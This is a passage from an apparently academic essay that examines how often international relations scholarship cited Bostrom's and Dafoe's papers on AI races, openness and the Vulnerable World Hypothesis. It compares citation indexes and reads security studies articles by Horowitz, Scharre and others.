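Intended readers probably mattered too. Dafoe addressed his agenda to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme risks, and he lists it as an institute report in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018). He and Garfinkel wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) for War on the Rocks, a website read by national security professionals, four months after the journal article.

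In a 2018 podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe advised newcomers to consider which community of scholars and policymakers they would be most comfortable in. He was talking about choosing research questions, but the advice applies equally well to choosing journals. Asked what he would say to people who doubted that superintelligence was coming soon, he offered to set it aside and talk about dangers from existing AI, including mass unemployment, surveillance and sensors that could reveal the location of nuclear-armed submarines. The two journal articles also leave superintelligence out, perhaps to suit sceptical readers, or perhaps because he and his co-authors did not need it for these questions.

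The hardest explanation to assess is that authors expected IR journals to reject work on superintelligence. Dafoe's remark makes this plausible, and core journals' editorial rules would have made some of the papers difficult to publish there. But he was discussing support for research in general and did not say that he or anyone else had avoided a journal for that reason.

Security studies journals also published some speculation. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a prediction of swarms of billions of drones, in a special issue on emerging technologies where such a paper clearly fit. Both their article and Ding and Dafoe's contributed to a debate that the journals' readers already cared about. In their notes, Ding and Dafoe thank anonymous reviewers for two refinements to their theory, one on countries that value economic and military strength differently and the other on borderline cases. The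 openness paper had no comparable IR theory for reviewers to refine.

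## How often later international relations work cited these papers

The race model, the openness article and "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" each have roughly 80 to 100 citations in the only index that covers all three, but the index does not show how many come from international relations (IR) work. The limited evidence available suggests that IR scholars cited *Superintelligence* more readily than the journal papers.

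### Total citations

The index is AcademicInfluence.com, a website that ranks scholars. Its undated page *Nick Bostrom* lists works from as late as 2022, so the counts date from that year or later. The table also gives figures from two other indexes and includes Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) for comparison. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Work | AcademicInfluence.com (2022 or later) | RePEc | Crossref (April 2026) |
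|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 611 | – | – |
| "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" | 323 | 41 (undated) | – |
| "Racing to the Precipice" | 103 | – | 85 |
| "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" | 92 | 14 (March 2025) | – |
| "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" | 80 | 14 (July 2025) | – |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. Crossref, which registers the digital identifiers of academic articles, counts citations from the reference lists that publishers deposit with it. According to its *Cited-by* page, publishers who don't deposit their own references are likely to see counts at least 20% too low. Crossref's figure for the race model is 18 lower than AcademicInfluence.com's, although it is probably newer. Because the figures come from different sources, the gap doesn't show that the paper lost citations.

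RePEc covers mainly economics, and its operators warn on author pages, such as *Lino Briguglio*, that they have so far analysed only a minority of works. This fits the table, where AcademicInfluence.com's counts are six to eight times as high as RePEc's. Bostrom's openness article, for example, has 14 citations in RePEc and 92 at AcademicInfluence.com.

AcademicInfluence.com wrongly credits Bostrom with a paper on fracture fluid, which has 44 citations. It also lists the openness article twice, the second time under what looks like the typesetter's file name, dated 2019 and with no citations.

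Citation totals for Nick Bostrom's whole career differ about tenfold between sources. His website lists more than 31,000 academic citations, while Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, lists 3,100 for 47 papers. Rankless counts only citations from indexed papers that have themselves been cited, which must explain part of the difference.

Rankless also sorts papers by field, but its labels are too broad to identify IR citations. An article in *International Security* and one in a sociology journal would both fall under "sociology and political science." Rankless puts only five of Bostrom's 47 papers in that category and 22 under astronomy and astrophysics, though some of his work on doomsday arguments does touch on cosmology.

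### The book and the papers

In AcademicInfluence.com's list, the book has more than twice as many citations as the three papers combined (611 versus 275). The papers rank 23rd, 25th and 26th among Bostrom's listed works, behind much of his writing on human enhancement and the simulation argument.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" has the fewest citations of the three, but it was published last. If the counts date from the end of 2022, it had gained about 26 citations a year since it appeared in print, compared with about 16 a year for each of the other two. If the counts are from a later date, the gap is smaller but still there. It is also the only one of the three that cites core IR journals, though that may be unrelated to its higher citation rate. The paper came out a few months before the pandemic, when many more people became interested in global catastrophes.

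The policy paper that Bostrom wrote with Dafoe and Flynn was cited much less. AcademicInfluence.com lists its versions separately, with 10, 9, 7 and 0 citations, and even the total of 26 is only a quarter of the race model's. The paper had a political scientist as a co-author and dealt directly with the governance of superintelligence, but this wasn't enough to attract many citations. Its changing title and its final place in an edited book probably reduced its citations.

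### Who cites Bostrom in RePEc

RePEc does name the works that cite Bostrom's 2013 article about existential risk in general. That article is not one of the three papers, but it has the same author and journal as two of them, so its citations give some idea of who reads his work in that journal.

RePEc's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* page lists 42 entries. None is an article in a core IR journal.

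| Where the citing work appeared | Entries |
|---|---|
| *Global Policy* | 9 |
| Journals on risk and natural hazards | 4 |
| Journals on climate, environment and sustainability | 8 |
| Working papers, preprints and repository copies | 9 |
| Other journals and conference papers | 11 |
| Unidentified | 1 |

Three of the nine *Global Policy* articles, including the openness article itself, have authors from FHI. Others cover subjects close to security studies. Matthew Rendall wrote about nuclear war as a "predictable surprise", and Nathan Sears proposed a security framework for the survival of humanity. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry asked whether such "existential security" would protect humanity or globalise power. So some debate about security took up Bostrom's work, but in the journal where he had published.

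The total of 42 overstates the number of separate works because RePEc lists some preprints alongside the published versions. Three of the entries are studies of co-authorship among Vietnamese social scientists. Each citation counts the same, whether it is a passing remark in a paper on another subject or a ten-page rebuttal.

The absence of core IR journals from the list is only weak evidence that the field seldom cited these papers, because RePEc's coverage is patchy. An article in *Security Studies* could have cited Bostrom without RePEc recording the citation. Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, accounts for three entries, so even the existential risk literature in the list comes partly from a few prolific people.

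### Seven articles on AI

Reference lists are better evidence, because they show both whether an author cites a paper and what for. A reasonable place to start is with seven articles about AI or existential threats, from journals that IR and security scholars read:

- Michael Horowitz, *Texas National Security Review*, 2018
- Kenneth Payne, *Survival*, 2018
- Matthijs Maas, *Contemporary Security Policy*, 2019
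- Benjamin Jensen, Christopher Whyte and Scott Cuomo, *International Studies Review*, 2020
- Nathan Sears, *Journal of Global Security Studies*, 2021
- Paul Scharre, *Texas National Security Review*, 2021
- Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, *International Security*, 2022

The sample is not random, and on the strictest reading only *International Security* is a core journal. Maas may not count as an outsider, because he was at GovAI by 2020. The 2018 articles appeared before the journal version of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", so they could have cited only a draft of it.

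The first 64 of the 130 notes in Horowitz's article contain one reference to *Superintelligence* and none to the three papers. The remaining notes have not been checked. The references in the other six articles have not been checked either, so those articles are not counted as citing or omitting the papers.

| Cited work | Articles known to cite it | Articles with a result |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 1 | 1 |
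| Race model | 0 | 1 (partial) |
| Openness article | 0 | 1 (partial) |
| "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" | 0 | 1 (partial) |

One article can't establish a rate. If a third of all international relations articles on AI cited at least one of the three papers, an article picked at random would still have a two-in-three chance of citing none of them, and a random sample of seven would have about a 6% chance of containing no citing article. Estimating the rate with any confidence would require a few dozen complete reference lists.

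Outside the sample, Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the race model and disputed one of its main assumptions in a core journal, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. But they had close links to people around the institute.

### What Horowitz used instead

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, asks which countries would gain military power from AI. He considers only *narrow* AI, meaning systems built for deliberately constrained tasks, such as the Go program AlphaGo. His argument therefore doesn't depend on *Superintelligence*, and his note only mentions the book, without citing a page.

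Horowitz nevertheless cited work from the institute's circle. His 64 notes cite a bestselling book, a set of slides by Dafoe and, twice, a survey of AI researchers that Dafoe co-authored, but none of the circle's refereed papers on strategy.

The openness article would have been relevant to Horowitz's argument. He calls AI an "enabler", more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, and argues that its effect on the balance of power depends on where the important advances come from. If they come from companies, and military algorithms resemble civilian ones, the technology will spread quickly and nobody will keep a lead for long. He compares this to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. If they come from defence research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders will keep their advantage and may extend it.

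Bostrom had asked much the same question the year before, when he considered whether shared research keeps competitors close together. But Horowitz could have come to it without Bostrom, because scholars of military innovation had studied the spread of weapons and tactics for decades. Horowitz had written a book on the subject, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010).

Horowitz also took from that literature an argument missing from Bostrom's papers, that a country can invent a technology and still fail to benefit from it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but first saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. On this view, power shifts towards countries that can reorganise their forces around an invention, and a leading military may find this especially hard because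 it sees little reason to change.

This is a serious objection to assuming that the first country to build a powerful AI would dominate the others. It is strongest for narrow AI, which people have to fit into existing organisations. A superintelligence could presumably work out how its owner should use it, though generals and officials would still have to follow the advice.

Horowitz also disagrees, in effect, with the race model about uncertainty. In the model, hiding capabilities can make a race safer, and a team that can't see its rival's ability averages over every level it might have. Horowitz argues that countries will struggle to measure one another's progress in AI, because nothing about it is as visible as an aircraft carrier under construction, and will therefore assume the worst about their rivals. The American panic over Soviet missiles in the 1950s fits his account better.

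A reference to Armstrong and colleagues would have fitted naturally in note 114, which follows a remark about countries having to race just to keep up. The first 64 notes are therefore weak evidence of whether he cited the race model. They are better evidence about the openness article, because they cover his introductory discussion of how AI might spread.

### Similar ideas in the other articles

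The subjects of the other six articles suggest where citations are most likely. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as machines get better at prediction, human judgement becomes more important in war. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo examine what militaries can and can't expect from AI, Payne asks whether it will revolutionise strategy, and Maas draws lessons for arms control from nuclear weapons. An author can discuss these subjects without mentioning superintelligence, although Maas's is close to the agreements that the race model leaves out.

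Sears is the most likely of the seven to cite the journal papers, because he studies international politics in the face of existential threats and had already cited Bostrom's 2013 article in *Global Policy*. If he does cite "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in an IR journal, the citation would come from a scholar of existential risk and would not show that IR scholars in general had noticed the paper.

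Scharre's case is harder to predict. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race but still sees dangers in military competition. One danger is that people who believe they are in an arms race will cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. This is nearly the same mechanism as in the race model, except that for Scharre a mistaken belief in the race is enough to cause the harm.

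The resemblance between Scharre's argument and that of Armstrong and colleagues isn't evidence of influence. Engineers have long known that people in a hurry test less, and Scharre could have got the idea from weapons programmes. If he cited Armstrong and colleagues, this would be a clear case of a security scholar applying their argument to ordinary military AI; otherwise, it would be an example of researchers in two fields reaching the same conclusion separately.

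Scharre also uses the Industrial Revolution to show how technology can change the distribution of power. An extract on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives his figures (CNAS 2021). Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

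These figures support part of Bostrom's case about decisive advantage, since a technological lead led to domination of most of the world. But it took more than a century, and the beneficiaries were a continent of rival states that then went to war with one another. No single country gained the kind of advantage Bostrom had in mind.

### Artificial general intelligence since 2025

The narrow focus of the earlier articles may explain more of the citation gap than the choice of journal. An author writing about drones and image recognition has little reason to cite a paper on superintelligence, whichever journal published it. IR scholars now write more about AGI, and that work would be a fairer test of whether the journal mattered.

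*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. Its contributors consider whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. Bostrom had distinguished the latter two dangers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", as types 2a and 1 respectively.

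The contributors argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Bostrom's openness article gives a reason to doubt this would work, because he thought basic AI research had too many uses to sort into safe and dangerous kinds. A cartel might avoid the problem by controlling finished systems instead of research, though many of these also have both military and civilian uses.

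Horowitz, who now directs Perry World House, has a new article in Texas National Security Review, "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability", according to the journal's 2026 podcast episode *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. It would be a good article to check next, because comparing its notes with those in his 2018 work would show whether his reading had changed.

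The Perry World House papers are commissioned work, not journal articles, so they don't belong in the sample. The sample has no refereed IR articles on AGI published since 2023, which are the articles most likely to cite the three papers. Whether they do is still unknown.

### Ideas without citations

Bostrom's vocabulary can also spread without the papers. Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* defines superintelligence in almost the same words as Bostrom. But it treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, whereas Bostrom's argument about takeoff depends on how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence.

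The article imagines a war in which two AGI systems destroy each other and, within hours, almost all advanced technology. Humanity is set back to seventeenth-century technology, and neither side is sure who won. The scenario is a useful contrast to Bostrom's, which has a single winner. The article also shows why citation counts can miss influence, since readers in the armed forces can learn about superintelligence from it without reading *Global Policy*.

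Work in law and public policy has cited the openness article. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a law paper, cites it in its fourth note. Chatham House, which publishes *International Affairs*, summarises Bostrom's argument and quotes his observation that leading developers were very open in 2017. It uses the article partly as a record of how AI companies behaved before they became more secretive. Chatham House is an international affairs institution, but its piece is not a refereed IR article.

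The clearest extension of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is Ćirković's 2025 reply in *Global Policy*, in which he calls Bostrom's article "widely cited". Ćirković is an astronomer, and Rankless lists him among Bostrom's co-authors. His reply is good evidence that the hypothesis interested people who already worked on existential risk, but it is no evidence that political scientists were interested.

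No published bibliometric study seems to divide these papers' citations by discipline, so we can't say how often IR work cites them compared with work in AI ethics, computer science or existential risk research. Sorting all the works that cite each paper by journal would produce the figures, and the two security studies articles that Dafoe co-wrote could serve as a comparison. If IR scholars cited those articles much more often than the earlier papers on superintelligence, that would support the view that venue and subject together limited the earlier papers' reach. It would not show how much each factor mattered, because the security studies articles differ from the superintelligence papers in both.
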